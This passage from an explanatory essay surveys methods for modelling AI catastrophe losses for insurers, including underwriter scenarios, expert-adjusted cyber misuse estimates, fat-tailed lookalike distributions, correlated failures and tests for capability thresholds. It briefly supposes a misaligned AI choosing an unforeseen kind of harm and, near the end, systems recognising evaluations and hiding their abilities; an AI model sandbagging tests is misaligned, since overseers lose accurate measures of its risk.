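This advantage comes partly from how the model is set up. Carpenter and colleagues measure the shortfall against their own process's result, and they assume that underwriters' errors about the size of losses average out to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerate, every new story makes the total less accurate. This danger is one reason Carpenter and colleagues keep the underwriters separate from the people who write the stories. Underwriters who didn't write a frightening story are freer to say that it will almost certainly never happen.

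Nobody can check the estimates until a disaster occurs, and the probabilities are harder to estimate than the losses. Insurers know which buildings they cover in Atlanta, so they can work out what contamination from a bomb would cost. But the chance of a bomb at one particular corner on one particular morning is practically zero, so each scenario has to represent a group of similar attacks. If underwriters define the group too narrowly, they miss most of the risk, and if they define it too broadly, they count some attacks under more than one scenario. Choosing the group is therefore a reference class problem, even though all the cases are imaginary.

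Carpenter and colleagues list other weaknesses. Their model treats disasters as independent, but a newly discovered software flaw could set off a series of attacks, and a failed power grid could bring down financial markets. Attackers might learn from published stories, and a misaligned AI might choose a kind of harm that people had not imagined and so were not watching for. Analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become too confident that no others remain.

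A story can show where someone could prevent the disaster, even if its probability estimates are poor, while a fitted power law gives only a probability. In the subway example, the AI company could watch for requests of that type, and security agencies could then check laboratories for the ingredients.

### Starting from a similar system

Other methods start with a real record and adjust it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first uses case histories and intelligence on attackers to estimate the risk of each kind of attack with little or no AI. Experts then judge how much AI changes each step, given its scores on hacking tests. A computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible losses. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, for a total of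 $20 million. If AI raises the number of attempts by half and the success rate to 4%, the total becomes $60 million.

The baseline in such a model can be fairly reliable, but the adjustment depends on the judgment of a few people. Nine experts estimated it for one scenario. For the others, the researchers experimented with using language models to make the estimates, which one expert then reviewed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still counts this approach as one of a few that form the foundation for modelling AI risks.

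Perrier's other proposal, in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), is to borrow the whole curve from a similar system without AI and attach a fat tail. For a warehouse robot, the analyst would start from records of older picking machines. With a small probability ε, the loss comes instead from a heavy-tailed curve:

expected loss = (1 − ε) × ordinary mean + ε × tail mean

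Suppose the mean loss is 1 in ordinary cases and 10,000 in the tail, and the chance of an extreme failure, ε, is 0.1%. The expected loss is then about 11, and doubling ε raises it to about 21. Nearly all of the expected loss comes from the tail, which experts chose by judgement. Perrier would correct ε as data arrive, but it takes about 3,000 cases without an extreme failure to be 95% confident that ε is below 0.1%, and AI may have changed a good deal by then.

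Failures that strike many customers at once are the hardest to estimate. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that there are no loss data from AI catastrophes to show how strongly such failures are linked, so analysts have to use cloud outages and similar events instead. The links may be strong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could reach a large part of the economy.

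Trout and colleagues also describe how an AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. After the September 11 attacks, the loss of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. The threshold between a moderate disaster and a much larger one would be in the economy rather than the AI, so even a thorough study of AI systems could miss it.

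### Telling a curve from a threshold

Mid-sized disasters would be the most direct evidence. Under a power law with exponent 1, for each AI accident that kills more than 10,000 people, there should be about ten that kill more than 1,000 and a hundred that kill more than 100. The first accident to kill more than 100 people would therefore have a 1% chance of killing more than 10,000. If it did, a threshold theory that had given that outcome a 50% chance would become 50 times as likely, relative to the power law, as it was before.

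An absence of mid-sized disasters is harder to interpret. After 500 fatal incidents, the same curve predicts about five with more than 100 deaths, and the chance of none is under 1%. Finding none would be good evidence against the curve. But it would fit equally well with AI being unable to do great harm and with AI becoming able to do so only past a threshold that no system had yet crossed. The death toll alone might not show which is true until after a catastrophe.

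The largest event in a growing record tends to get larger even if nothing else changes. If the size of incidents follows a power law with an exponent of 1.1, ten times as many incidents make the largest about eight times as big. This weakens the evidence offered by Trout and colleagues, who think the most severe incidents are getting worse and contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025 and 2026. A rise in the share of incidents above some fixed size, such as ten deaths, would be better evidence of a fatter tail, provided reporters had not simply become more interested in serious incidents.

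Investigating the causes of accidents can reveal more than counting them. If large and small accidents have the same causes and differ mainly in how many machines were connected, a smooth curve from small to large is plausible. If a large disaster would need some step that no system has yet managed, small accidents come from a different process and are a poor guide to large ones.

Researchers can also look for thresholds in simulations by giving agents more computing power, more access or more copies of themselves, and measuring the damage at each level. A steady rise would support extrapolation from small harms, while a long flat stretch followed by a jump would count against it. For harms that require many steps, researchers can track the success rate on each step before any agent completes the whole sequence. These tests could fail if a system recognised them and hid its abilities. They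 also can't settle the dispute about superintelligent AI, because someone who expects it to kill either everyone or no one can accept a smooth curve for every earlier system.
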